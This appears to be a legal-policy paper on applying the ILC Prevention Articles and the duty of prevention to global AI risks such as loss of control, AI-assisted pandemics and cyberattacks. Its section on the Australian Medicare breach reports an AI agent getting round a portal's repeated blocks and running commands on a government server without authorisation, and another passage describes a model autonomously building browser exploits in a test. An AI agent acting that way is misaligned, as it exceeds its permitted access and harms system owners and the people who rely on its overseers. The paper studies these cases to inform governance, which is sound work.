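Letting a state act over its neighbours' objections is easier to accept if the state must make good any damage later. The International Law Commission's 1996 draft let a state proceed "at its own risk" after talks failed, and provided for compensation or other relief if significant harm followed, on the principle that the victim should not bear the entire loss. The 2001 Articles kept the permission to proceed but left out the phrase about risk and the rules on compensation. This history supports the argument that going ahead without consent is tolerable only where somebody can repair the harm.

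The ILC returned to compensation in its *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006). The principles cover the same activities as the Articles and assume that the state of origin has met all its duties of prevention. Under Principle 4, that state should ensure that victims can obtain "prompt and adequate compensation". It should make the operator liable without proof of fault and require the operator to hold insurance or another financial guarantee. In appropriate cases, it should also require an industry-wide fund. If these measures are not enough, the state should ensure that additional money is available.

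These principles are not binding, and they do not necessarily require the state itself to pay. Compensation can count as adequate even if it is less than the victim's loss, provided that it is not arbitrary or grossly disproportionate. Operators' liability may also be limited, though the ILC says the limit should be high enough to reflect the size of the risk. It cites a 1997 nuclear convention that makes operators liable for at least 300 million Special Drawing Rights (an International Monetary Fund unit of account) per accident, and another that may add more than $1 billion, but a pandemic could cost many times as much.

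A low limit also does little to change A's decision. Suppose, in the hypothetical case, that A and its developer would have to pay the other states up to 1,000 after a disaster. At a probability of 1%, this adds only 10 to A's expected loss, so A still expects to gain 50 and proceeds. A would refuse only if the payment exceeded 6,000, which is sixty times its gain from the project. It would have to raise this money just after losing 4,000 itself.

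Insurance would not easily fill the gap. According to the ILC, the availability of insurance depends mostly on how precisely the operator can identify the risk, including the likely number of claims. Tran argues that the probability and severity of AI risks are indeterminate, and that no single state could remedy the worst harms. Insurers normally use premiums from many customers to pay the few who suffer a loss. A disaster that struck every country would produce claims everywhere at once and might destroy the assets insurers would need to pay them.

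AI-assisted pandemics and cyberattacks raise a further difficulty because, as the International Law Commission notes, liability regimes commonly excuse an operator if a third party's intentional wrongdoing wholly caused the damage. If a terrorist made a pathogen with a developer's model, the developer could try to use this exception. Victims would answer that the developer's weak safeguards contributed to the attack, so the terrorist did not wholly cause the damage. They would still have to prove a causal link between the model and the disease, since even liability without fault requires one.

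The strength of the argument from repair therefore depends on the kind of AI risk. Much of the damage from a cyberattack that shut down payment systems for a week would be financial, and compensation could cover a good part of it. After a pandemic, money could help survivors but could not bring back the dead. If people permanently lost control of a powerful AI system, there might be no functioning court to order compensation or treasury to pay it, and in the worst case no victims left to receive it.

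But the test would forbid far too much if it ruled out every activity that could cause irreparable harm. An explosion at a chemical plant can kill people in the next country, yet the Articles allow a state to authorize the plant without its neighbour's consent. The ILC acknowledges in the Commentary that compensation often cannot restore the earlier situation, but it treats this as a reason to prefer prevention, and under Article 10(a) the possibility of repair is only one factor. To be defensible, the test would have to cover only harm from which the world as a whole could not recover. Adopting that test would change the Articles, since Article 9(3) makes no exception for such harm.

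### What a veto would block

In the hypothetical case, a veto would protect the other states from a bad project, but it would also stop good ones. Suppose that each of the 192 states independently has a 2% chance of refusing consent. The chance that all of them agree is then 0.98¹⁹², or about 2%, compared with 98% for a single neighbour. For the odds of unanimous consent to be at least even, each state's chance of refusing could be no more than about 0.36%.

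Governments do not decide independently. Allies often take the same position, which makes unanimity more likely than calculated here. But many governments might never reply, and their silence would count as a refusal under a rule that required express consent.

Even useful work would have low odds of unanimous consent. Suppose that better safeguards reduce the chance of disaster in the example from 1% to 0.1%, at no extra cost. The world's expected loss falls to 20, so the project is worth 130 overall, and the other states as a group gain 34. If each state's chance of refusing stayed the same, the project would still have only about a 2% chance of unanimous consent. A government might refuse because of an unrelated quarrel, or to let its own developers catch up. It could also demand payment. If each state asked for 1 in return for its consent, the total would be 192, twice what A expected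 to gain.

Without a veto, the world expects to lose 50 on each project with a 1% risk and to gain 130 on each project with a 0.1% risk. If a veto would stop nearly all projects of both kinds, the world is better off with it only if the harmful projects outnumber the useful ones by more than about two and a half to one. This calculation assumes that the world could recover from a disaster. Someone who thinks it might not recover would give the harmful projects far more weight. Someone who wants all frontier training to stop for now would see the near-certainty of a refusal as an advantage.

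The case against a veto is strongest when states can refuse for any reason, which the *Lake Lanoux* arbitrators called "unconditional and arbitrary opposition". It is weaker when states can object only to harm from which the world could not recover. States could borrow the standard in Article 11 and require an objector to provide a documented explanation and have a serious, substantiated belief that the project risks such harm. They could also use a voting rule under which a few refusals would not block a project. Either way, they would need a body to decide whether an objection was justified, and the fact-finding commission in Article 19 has no power to do that.

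## Does it matter that the Articles leave out harm to areas beyond any state?

The Prevention Articles protect people, property and the environment only in places under some state's jurisdiction or control. Damage to the open ocean, the atmosphere or an orbit counts only if it causes harm in such a place. This leaves a gap, because the principle behind the Articles also covers the global commons.

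### A wide principle and a narrow definition

In its commentary on Article 3, the International Law Commission traces the duty of prevention to Principle 21 of the UN's 1972 Stockholm Declaration on the environment. Under Principle 21, states may exploit their own resources but must ensure that activities under their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states "or of areas beyond the limits of national jurisdiction". The ILC quotes these words and adds that the Articles make the principle more specific. The Articles also make it narrower, because the definition of transboundary harm in Article 2(c) does not cover areas beyond national jurisdiction.

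Suppose a tanker rams another country's ship on the high seas and spills its oil. The damage to the ship is transboundary harm, because the ship is under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies. The oil slick is transboundary harm only if it reaches a coast or another ship.

The exclusion depends on where the harm occurs, not where the activity takes place. The ILC lists activities in outer space and on the high seas among those a state may control without a territorial link. A data centre on a ship in mid-ocean would therefore have a state of origin, and the Articles would apply if its models endangered people on land.

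The customary duty of prevention is wider than the Articles. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ said the duty covers the environment of other states "or of areas beyond national control". A state that damages the high seas may therefore breach customary law even if the Articles don't cover the damage. But Brunnée and Schrijver (2023), in *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Global Commons*, found little concrete state practice on this part of the duty. States have endorsed it in UN resolutions and the preambles of treaties, but have dealt with actual problems through separate treaties.

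### Why the ILC did not include the commons

Julio Barboza, who led the ILC's work on the topic before Pemmaraju, considered extending it to the commons in his sixth report (1990). He saw no difficulty where an accident on the high seas injured people or damaged property, because the victims or owners would be nationals of some state, which would then be the affected state. Damage to the environment alone was much harder to fit in.

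Barboza gave three reasons. The law had almost never treated such damage as a ground for liability, and the closest precedent was a 1988 convention on mining in Antarctica. Nobody could measure the damage precisely enough to set a threshold. And nobody could show with certainty that a particular injury to the commons would lead to a particular injury to people. His example was the greenhouse effect. In 1990 he thought the recent warming might be temporary but warned that the harm could be immense and irreversible. The gases came from millions of factories, power plants, homes and cars, so it might be impossible to identify either a state of origin or an affected state.

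He thought existing law attached no consequences to this kind of damage and that this had to change, so he did not conclude that the ILC should leave the commons out. He suggested a convention that would declare the environment of the commons a collective interest of all its parties, which would automatically make every party an affected state. Discharges above an agreed level would count as harm without proof that anyone had suffered, and would lead to consultations instead of a ban.

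The ILC had little time left to discuss the idea. According to the annual report of the International Law Commission (1990), only a few members spoke, and most wanted some form of regulation. One proposed international class actions, backed by insurance and voluntary funds. Another feared that including the commons would disrupt progress on an already complicated topic, and a third thought the commons could be a separate topic. In 1991, a member named Hayes said that the ILC should draft rules if none existed, but only after further study (International Law Commission, *Compte rendu analytique de la 2226e séance*, 1991).

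Strictly speaking, the International Law Commission (ILC) never removed the commons from the text. Barboza's 1990 draft already limited transboundary harm to places under another state's jurisdiction or control, and the ILC did not adopt his suggestion to extend it beyond those places. The ILC's 1996 draft kept the limit, although its commentary also quoted Principle 21.

Pemmaraju gives two explanations for the omission. First, states were already protecting the commons by banning certain substances or activities, and a state that broke such a ban would be responsible under the law on wrongful acts, which the ILC was drafting separately. Second, damage to the commons did not readily fit a topic about liability unless it had physical, quantifiable effects on people, property or resources under some state's control.

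The second explanation is weaker for the final Articles than for the earlier drafts, because the final Articles leave out compensation. To fix compensation, a court has to measure the damage, and there is still no settled way to do that for the commons. Craik, in *Liability for Environmental Harm to the Global Commons*, asks which kinds of harm to the commons should be compensable at all. But a state can assess and reduce a risk to the ocean without putting a price on the damage, although it still needs some idea of how much damage is significant.

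### Later texts that cover the commons

The ILC returned to the subject in its 2021 guidelines on the protection of the atmosphere. As Brunnée and Schrijver explain, the guidelines distinguish atmospheric pollution, which crosses from one state into another, from atmospheric degradation, a global problem such as ozone depletion or climate change. The fumes in *Trail Smelter* were pollution in this sense. By including degradation, the ILC at last dealt with damage that has no particular victim state, but it acknowledged that the existence of a customary duty to prevent global degradation was "still somewhat unsettled".

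In *A Review of the International Law Commission's Guidelines*, Mayer attributes much of this caution to politics. Some states and some ILC members opposed the project from the start, so it went ahead under an "Understanding" that ruled out discussion of most of the relevant legal concepts. After long debate, the ILC also left out the idea that the atmosphere is a common concern of humankind. Mayer was reviewing the 2018 draft, which he called incomplete and at times regressive.

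The Institut de Droit International (Institute of International Law) went further in August 2025 with its resolution *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction*, which covers the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. Brunnée and Schrijver were its rapporteurs, and Pemmaraju was a member of the commission that worked on it. The Institut cannot bind states, but it presents the duties in the resolution as part of general international law.

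Much of the resolution follows the Articles. Like them, it requires due diligence and defines risk to include a low probability of disaster, though it also expressly mentions long-term effects. Due diligence includes precautionary measures where harm could be serious or irreversible. The resolution's procedure differs more from that of the Articles.

| | Prevention Articles | 2025 resolution |
|---|---|---|
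| Protected places | Those under another state's jurisdiction or control | High seas, deep seabed, atmosphere outside national airspace |
| Protected interests | People, property and the environment | The natural environment only |
| Who receives notice | States likely to be affected | All other states |
| Wait for replies | Up to six months | No fixed period |
| Aim of consultations | Acceptable preventive measures, based on an equitable balance of interests | Appropriate measures to prevent the harm |
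| If consultations fail | The state of origin may go ahead | No express rule |

The resolution also entitles any state to invoke a breach. It omits outer space, which a UN commission on the environment listed among the global commons in 1987, so neither text covers damage to an orbit.

### Which AI harms fall outside the Articles?

#### Harm to people and property

Loss of control, an AI-assisted pandemic or a large cyberattack would mainly injure people and damage property inside states. The Articles cover this harm everywhere except in the state of origin. They also cover harm to the crew of another country's ship. The same reasoning applies to satellites, because the 1967 Outer Space Treaty leaves a satellite under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it. If a faulty AI controller steered one country's satellite into another's, the damage would be transboundary harm.

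Damage to a cable on the deep seabed is less straightforward. On Barboza's approach, it would count because the cable's owner has a nationality. Article 2(c) instead depends on where the harm occurs, and no state has jurisdiction over the deep seabed as it does over a ship. But people ashore would lose their connections, and that loss would occur inside states.

#### Harm to the ocean, orbit or atmosphere alone

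Suppose AI systems run a fleet of mining machines on the deep seabed, and a fault could make them destroy a large area of habitat. If nobody on land or at sea would suffer, the Articles would not require the state in control of the machines to issue a permit, assess the risk or notify anyone. The law of the sea has its own rules for seabed mining, but the Articles would add nothing to them. The Articles also would not cover a cloud of debris from a satellite collision if the only harm were to the orbit itself.

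Leaving out harm to areas beyond any state matters less than it first appears, because the Articles apply to risk. Barboza feared that damage to the commons might become irreversible before anyone could show an injury to people. Under the Articles, a state does not have to wait for that injury. If debris would probably hit other countries' satellites, the risk to those satellites is enough for the Articles to apply. Long chains of cause and effect are harder to cover, since the International Law Commission requires a specific physical link between the activity and the harm abroad.

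#### Harm to humanity, future generations and shared information

Some people would say that human extinction is a loss to humanity as a whole, beyond the deaths in each country. The Articles cover those deaths but have no separate category for the wider loss. Barboza's 1990 draft listed the "general interests of the community as a whole" among the factors in the balance of interests. Article 10 does not list them, although a government could still raise them.

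The Articles partly cover future generations. Article 2 limits harm by place but not by time, so a model released today that could kill people in Kenya in sixty years would carry a risk of harm to persons in another state, even if those people are not yet born. The ICJ also considered future generations in its 1996 opinion, which said that the environment represents the living space and health of human beings, "including generations unborn". People who would never exist because a disaster had ended the human species are much harder to include, because they would have no territory and philosophers disagree about whether never being born can harm anyone.

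Brunnée and Schrijver mention writers who treat the internet and software code as commons, but they confine their own work to natural systems. If AI-generated falsehoods made the web useless as a source of news, the main obstacle to applying the Articles would be the type of harm rather than the exclusion of the commons, because the readers would be inside states. Article 2(b) requires harm to persons, property or the environment, and Article 1 requires it to arise through the activity's physical consequences. The ILC added the physical requirement to exclude harm from monetary, socio-economic and similar policies, and a loss of trust in the news looks more like that kind of harm than like fumes from a smelter. Extending Article 2(c) to the commons would not change these requirements.

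### Would covering the commons change what a state must do?

Covering harm to areas beyond any state would probably change very little for a global AI catastrophe. State A would already have to notify all 192 other governments, and including the high seas would not add any. A risk of this size already requires the strictest due diligence, and the precautions that keep a model under control protect both people and the ocean.

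AI also differs from climate change in how the harm reaches its victims. Greenhouse gases cause harm by altering the atmosphere, so it is hard to connect a power station with a flood abroad under a rule that leaves out the atmosphere. A dangerous AI model would act mostly through computers, laboratories and power grids, nearly all of which are inside states.

There are two objections to this reassuring view. One is that harm can be large in total but small in each country. Suppose an AI-driven fault in widely used software destroyed equipment worth $5 million in each of the 192 other states. The total would be $960 million, but the loss in a large economy might be too small to count as significant. The Articles do not say whether to add the losses together, though the Commentary gives some support for doing so by referring to detrimental effects "in other States", in the plural. Under Barboza's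 scheme for the commons, the parties would have agreed on a level in advance, and exceeding it would have counted as harm to all of them.

The other objection is more serious. The commons were difficult to include because Barboza could not readily identify a state of origin for damage that built up from millions of sources. The same problem may arise if several states train dangerous models. Even if all the victims are inside states, it may be unclear how much each state's project added to the danger. Barboza's 1990 draft listed an activity's likely cumulative effects among the factors states might consider when balancing their interests, but Article 10 does not mention them. An agreed limit for every party, such as a ceiling on computing power for training, would be closer to his proposal for the commons than to anything in the final Articles.

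The Articles' omission of harm to areas beyond any state is therefore a minor defect for a single project that could kill people in every country. The ILC's decision not to develop rules for collective interests matters more when the danger comes from many projects at once.

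## Which AI risks have one identifiable state of origin?

An AI project in a single data centre has an identifiable state of origin, because the data centre is in one country. An AI risk may not have one, because several projects may add to it or may each be able to cause the whole disaster. The Prevention Articles assign duties for one activity at a time, so it matters how many activities could cause the harm and whether one of them would be enough.

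### Three structures of risk

In a single-source risk, one activity could cause the harm, and other people's conduct makes little difference. The smelter in *Trail Smelter* posed this kind of risk. In a cumulative risk, such as the one from greenhouse gases, many sources each add a little to the harm. In an any-source risk, any one of several activities could cause the whole disaster alone. For example, if several laboratories store a dangerous virus, a leak from one could start a pandemic even if the others are secure.

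| | Single source | Cumulative | Any source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the harm | One activity | Many small contributions | Any one of several activities |
| Example outside AI | A smelter near a border | Greenhouse gas emissions | A leak from a virus laboratory |
| AI example | An agent that breaks into a foreign website | AI-generated falsehoods across the web | Loss of control over a frontier model |
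| Effect of perfect care by one source | Removes the risk | Reduces the harm slightly | Leaves the risk from the other sources |

The Articles cover an activity only if it carries a risk of significant harm by itself. An activity that adds a little to a cumulative harm, such as running one coal-fired power station, may fall below that threshold. If every contributing activity does, the harm has no state of origin, however large the total. Developing an AI model that could cause a global disaster alone is well above the threshold, so it fits the Articles more easily in this respect. If projects in several states could each cause such a disaster (an any-source risk), each of those states is a state of origin with a full set of duties.

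Tran separates catastrophes that could happen suddenly, such as an AI-enabled military system escalating a conflict, from harms that build up through cultural, informational or environmental effects. The gradual harms are mostly cumulative. Loss of control and AI-assisted pandemics are any-source risks if more than one developer has a sufficiently capable model. Cyberattacks can take all three forms. One agent may attack one country, thousands of petty criminals may each do a little damage, or a single attack may spread on its own to every country.

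A single source can also have victims in many countries. In December 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by the US company xAI, began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people who had not consented, including children. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* describes how Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, Britain opened an investigation and French authorities raided an office in Paris. The company then blocked the images only in countries where they were illegal. The Articles probably do not cover this kind of harm, because it does not arise through physical consequences. But everyone knew which company was responsible and where it was based. Foreign regulators had difficulty because none could make xAI change the product outside their own territory.

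### The Australian Medicare breach

In June 2026, an AI agent belonging to the US company OpenAI broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), OpenAI's researchers were using an internal model to research public spending on medicines. After the portal repeatedly blocked its requests, the agent found a way around the blocks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model and had already failed to obtain non-public data from another Australian health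 agency. It ran commands on the portal's server without an account or password, read internal program files and wrote a small test file.

In Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calls the impact "relatively minor" because the agent accessed aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data.

OpenAI took almost twelve weeks to notify Australia of the breach. Information Age reports that the company's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed the agency in charge of the portal on 10 September, using an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff found the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI's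 *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the breach and the company's response.

The two-state model describes this incident well. One developer's agent entered one government's system, and the developer's own records connected the two. If the agent ran on computers in the United States, the United States was the state of origin and Australia the affected state. If it ran in a data centre elsewhere, the host state would have had the first claim to jurisdiction, but only a few states could have been the state of origin.

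The harm was probably too small to count as significant. But the Articles cover the risk of harm, and a similar agent could do far more damage in the network of a hospital or power company.

The Articles' model would have fitted less well before the run. A risk assessor could have predicted that an agent with internet access might break into a foreign website, but could hardly have known that the website would be Australian. The United States would have had to treat every country with computers online as likely to be affected. The duties that apply once an activity is under way suit this kind of case better, because by then the victim is known. Under Article 12, the United States would have had to give Australia the relevant information in time for Australia to use it.

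The Articles bind states, but in this case a company discovered the breach and sent the email. A government can pass on only what it knows, so it would need domestic rules requiring developers to look for such incidents and report them. The affected state would also need to check for warnings at night, since a prompt warning is of little use if nobody reads it promptly.

States may already have a duty to make such rules. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says that international law arguably requires states to take care when they allow companies to develop or deploy AI agents on their territory. It cautions that a state is usually responsible only for harm it could have foreseen, and that an agent's actions may be unpredictable. After the Medicare breach, a government would find it harder to call a similar break-in unforeseeable.

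### Where developers build frontier AI

Training a frontier model takes a lot of computing power, so the location of AI chips is a rough guide to which states could host the training. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18% for all other countries.

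The American share of global AI computing power is growing, and reached 78% in the first half of 2026 according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China's share is larger when measured by number of chips, at about 18% of the world total, but many of those chips are less powerful models. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the US company Nvidia in 2026.

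The most capable models are even more concentrated than the chips. On Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many tests, US developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Using Epoch AI's database of notable models, Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used in frontier training.

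Two states can still contain many AI developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and dozens of strong ones in China. China would be the state of origin for all the Chinese companies' projects.

Estimates of how far China is behind depend on the test. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took models whose weights anyone can download and found when a publicly available closed model first matched each one's score. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. A week earlier, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind.

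Public tests may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 sets of tests and found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a test whose questions they have seen. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

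The more evenly matched the United States and China are in AI, the harder it is for either to follow the Articles alone. If the United States notified every other state of a new model and waited the full six months for replies, a Chinese developer three months behind could reach the same level during the wait, but one nine months behind could not.

### What blurs the origin

#### Open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people in any country can copy the model, alter it and run it on their own or rented computers. Training the model was an activity with one state of origin, and running a copy is a separate activity whose state of origin is wherever the user runs it. The state where the training took place can regulate publication, but after that it has little control over what foreign users do.

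Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which researchers gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model used the fixes to find the flaws, and without human help it built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The attacks were webpages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. The researchers worked offline and could not repeat the result with Chrome, so the test does not prove that every browser is open to attack. But an attacker with a similar budget could work from almost any country.

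If such an attack harmed people abroad, a court might have to consider two states. China could have a duty of care over the model's release, and the attacker's state over its use. In an example from Tran, a company in South-East Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice. The local company's liability is fairly clear, but it is legally unsettled whether the American developer is liable too.

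Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer gap for hacking and other cyber skills. So a dangerous ability might start with one or two developers and be available in every country by the following year, unless governments or developers stopped the release of open-weight models that have it.

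#### Theft and imitation

A thief who copies a model's secret weights can run the model in another country. The state that authorized the training still has duties, because theft is foreseeable and due diligence would include checking that the developer protects the weights. That state would not be in breach merely because a thief succeeded. The state where the thief runs the copy has control over that activity but may have had no way of knowing about it. If the copy causes a disaster, it is possible that neither state is responsible.

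A rival can also imitate a model without stealing it, by training its own model on the stronger model's answers. Ahmed lists a crackdown on this practice, called distillation, among the pressures on Chinese companies. The imitation's state of origin is normally easy to identify, since the rival still has to train it somewhere. But the state that hosts the original developer may have created a second source of risk without authorizing it.

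#### Data centres abroad

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. A developer based in state A might therefore train a model in a data centre in state C, using chips rented from an owner in state B. C is a state of origin because it has territorial jurisdiction over the training. A may also be one, because Article 2(d) covers the state where the activity is planned. The owner's presence in B would probably not make B a state of origin, unless B also controlled how the developer used the chips.

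C may have cheap land and electricity but few AI specialists, and would then have to evaluate a risk that A understands much better. An affected state can also become a host. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the industry sees Australia as a key location for AI data centres because of its land and renewable energy.

Governments do not always know where AI chips are. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced ones to China, but smugglers get around the controls. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips with the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s had reached China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites a separate estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025.

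Mismatched trade records are part of the evidence for chip smuggling. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. The destination country is known in this case, so the smuggling mainly obscures how much computing power China has. The same methods could in principle supply a project in a country that nobody suspects, though a large data centre's size and electricity demand make it hard to hide.

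#### Training spread over several countries

Suppose a developer splits a training run equally between data centres in states A, B and C. None of them hosts enough of the work to produce the model, but each hosts part of an activity that could cause a disaster, so all three would have to comply with the Articles. The developer would need three permits, and if one state refused, the developer would at least have to find computers elsewhere.

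The case is more awkward if the stages take place one after another. A company could do most of the training in A and then move the weights to B, where it adds the skills that make the model dangerous. A might have authorized the model while it was still fairly safe. The added skills could be a major change that requires a new permit under Article 6, but B would have to issue it. If B's rules were lax, A's careful assessment would not protect people from the final version.

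#### Chips and staff from elsewhere

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. TIME reports that China produces far more top AI researchers than the United States, and that many of them end up working in the United States. The United States is still the state of origin of a model trained in California, even if the chips were made in Taiwan and some of the researchers are Chinese.

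Foreign suppliers therefore obscure the state of origin less than open weights do. They can even make it easier to count the states of origin, since a country new to frontier AI could hardly start a large project without buying chips that others could trace.

### Ten independent sources

Suppose, hypothetically, that ten states each host one frontier project and that each project has a 2% chance of causing a global catastrophe. If the projects are independent, the chance that all ten avoid it is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

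1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18.3%.

If one state takes perfect care and removes its own risk entirely, nine sources remain:

1 − 0.98⁹ = 16.6%.

The careful state has lowered the danger by 1.7 percentage points, nearly the full 2% chance from its own project. Every country shares the benefit, but the careful state has carried the whole burden, and its own people still face more than nine tenths of the original danger. If all ten states halved their risks, the total would fall to 9.6%, about the same as if five states removed theirs and the other five did nothing.

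Due diligence under the Articles applies to each state separately, so every state could comply and the world could still face a high total risk. A careful government might well refuse to authorize a project with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. But if ten states each authorized a project with a 0.2% chance, the combined risk would also be about 2%.

#### What the independence assumption leaves out

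The ten projects might share a weakness, such as a flawed safety method, and fail in the same circumstances. As long as each project's own risk stays at 2%, the total risk is between 2% and 20%. It reaches 20% if no two projects could ever fail together. If either all of them fail or none does, the total is 2%, but one state's perfect care would not reduce it at all.

Competition can change each project's risk. According to Just Security, competitive pressure leads developers to release products faster and cut corners on safety, even when their leaders would prefer caution. If one state's restraint encourages the other nine to hurry, and each of their risks rises from 2% to just over 2.2%, the total returns to 18.3% and the benefit disappears. Restraint could instead lead the other states to slow down, if they hurry mainly because they fear falling behind the state that showed restraint.

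If the careful state stops its project, the developer could restart it elsewhere. If the relocated project has the same 2% risk, the total remains 18.3%. If the new host is less careful and the project's risk is 4%, the total rises to 20.0%. The total falls to 16.6% only if the project ends for good.

States can also reduce each other's risks by sharing better safety methods. If one state's method reduced all ten risks to 1%, the combined risk would fall to 9.6%. A country with capable researchers could do far more good by publishing such a method than by shutting down its own project.

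### Can every state be a source, or only a few?

The figures for computing power support the view that the United States and China matter most for now, at least for loss of control. If the danger comes from the newest and most capable models, it will probably appear first in the United States, and China is the next most likely place. Most other states have neither the chips nor a frontier developer. Any of them could be a source in the long run, but saying so would distract from the governments that can act today.

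Suppose instead that the risk in the ten-source example is concentrated, with two states each having an 8% risk and the other eight 0.5% each. The total is 18.7%, much as before. But perfect care by the two large sources would reduce it to 3.9%, whereas perfect care by all eight small ones would only reduce it to 15.4%. An agreement between two governments could then remove most of the risk.

Open-weight models are the main reason to think that many more states matter, because running a downloaded model takes far less computing power than training it. The Firefox test suggests that users in almost any country can already cause harm through cyberattacks, although global harm would take more than one browser flaw. An AI-assisted pandemic falls between cyberattacks and loss of control, because a user anywhere might get help from an open-weight model but would still need materials and laboratory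 skills.

Many AI chips are also outside the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that frontier developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power in May 2026. But much of the rest is also under American control, since Epoch AI attributes 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 to five American companies. The spare capacity therefore doesn't mean that dozens of countries could build a frontier model.

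On this evidence, the narrower view is more convincing for loss of control and the wider one for cyberattacks. This could change quickly. More states would have to count as sources of loss of control if a developer in a third country trained a frontier model, if a new method made such training much cheaper, or if an open-weight model showed the abilities that loss of control requires. A longer delay before open-weight models catch up would favour the narrower view. So would safeguards that still worked after users altered a downloaded model, because the developer's home state could then still limit what people did with it abroad.

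## Does the duty to prevent harm apply when all states create and bear the risk?

In July 2025 the ICJ held that the customary duty of prevention applies to climate change, a harm that every state helps to cause and every state suffers. The court was not asked about AI, and parts of its reasoning depend on features that AI risk lacks. At present every state is exposed to a global AI disaster, but only a few host projects that could cause one.

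### What the ICJ decided about climate change

The UN General Assembly requested the ICJ's advisory opinion in March 2023, after a campaign that law students started and Vanuatu led. The court answered unanimously (Foster, 2025, *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion*). Advisory opinions are not binding, but they can clarify binding rules.

The participating states generally agreed that a duty to prevent environmental harm exists, but they disagreed about its scope. Most thought it covered climate change. According to the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), others replied that the duty covers only direct cross-border harm, the kind the ICJ had dealt with before, and that climate change is different because it is cumulative and global.

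The ICJ rejected this view and concluded that the duty also applies to "global environmental concerns". It relied on its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which had already extended the duty to areas beyond national control. If the duty protects places that belong to no state, it cannot be only about harm that passes from one country into another. In 2021 the ILC had still regarded the duty's application to global concerns as somewhat unsettled. Brunnée, in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, welcomes the ruling because all the ICJ's earlier judgments on prevention came from disputes about transboundary impacts.

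The ICJ called climate change "a quintessentially universal risk to all States", since all of them contribute to it, though to very different degrees, and all feel its effects. What due diligence requires normally depends on the circumstances of each case. For a risk this general and urgent, the ICJ thought there should also be a stringent general standard of conduct, adjusted for each state's responsibility and capabilities.

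The ICJ then dealt with activities that each add only a little to the harm, such as running one coal-fired power station. It said that a state can have a duty to act even if an activity is insignificant in isolation and the state's share of the harm is hard to identify, because the risk comes from the sum of all emissions. Brunnée thinks this refutes the "drop in the ocean" argument. She links the ICJ's reasoning to a 2024 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights said that a state cannot evade its responsibility by pointing to other states.

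The duty also applies before any harm occurs. Some earlier ICJ judgments had suggested that a state that failed to carry out an assessment or give notice broke the substantive rule only if damage followed. In Brunnée's reading, the ICJ has now made clear that a state can be in breach as soon as its measures fall short of what the risk requires. This timing matters because a duty that arose only after the harm would be useless for a disaster that might leave nobody to complain.

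### The law of the sea tribunal's 2024 opinion

Much of this reasoning first appeared in an opinion that the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea issued on 21 May 2024 at the request of a group of small island states. The tribunal found that states have duties concerning greenhouse gases because the gases pollute the sea. It judged risk by combining probability with severity, and said that activities that look minor alone may have significant effects together with others. It also called for a stringent standard of care and a precautionary approach. The ICJ adopted all these points, often in the tribunal's own words.

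The 2024 opinion alone would not have helped much with AI, because the tribunal was interpreting a treaty about the sea. But the ICJ used the same ideas to explain customary law, which binds states even if they have not signed a treaty. Foster gives the example of the United States, which still has customary duties on climate change after leaving the Paris Agreement. If similar duties exist for AI, a state with frontier developers could not avoid them by staying out of a treaty.

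### Assessment, notice and cooperation for a shared risk

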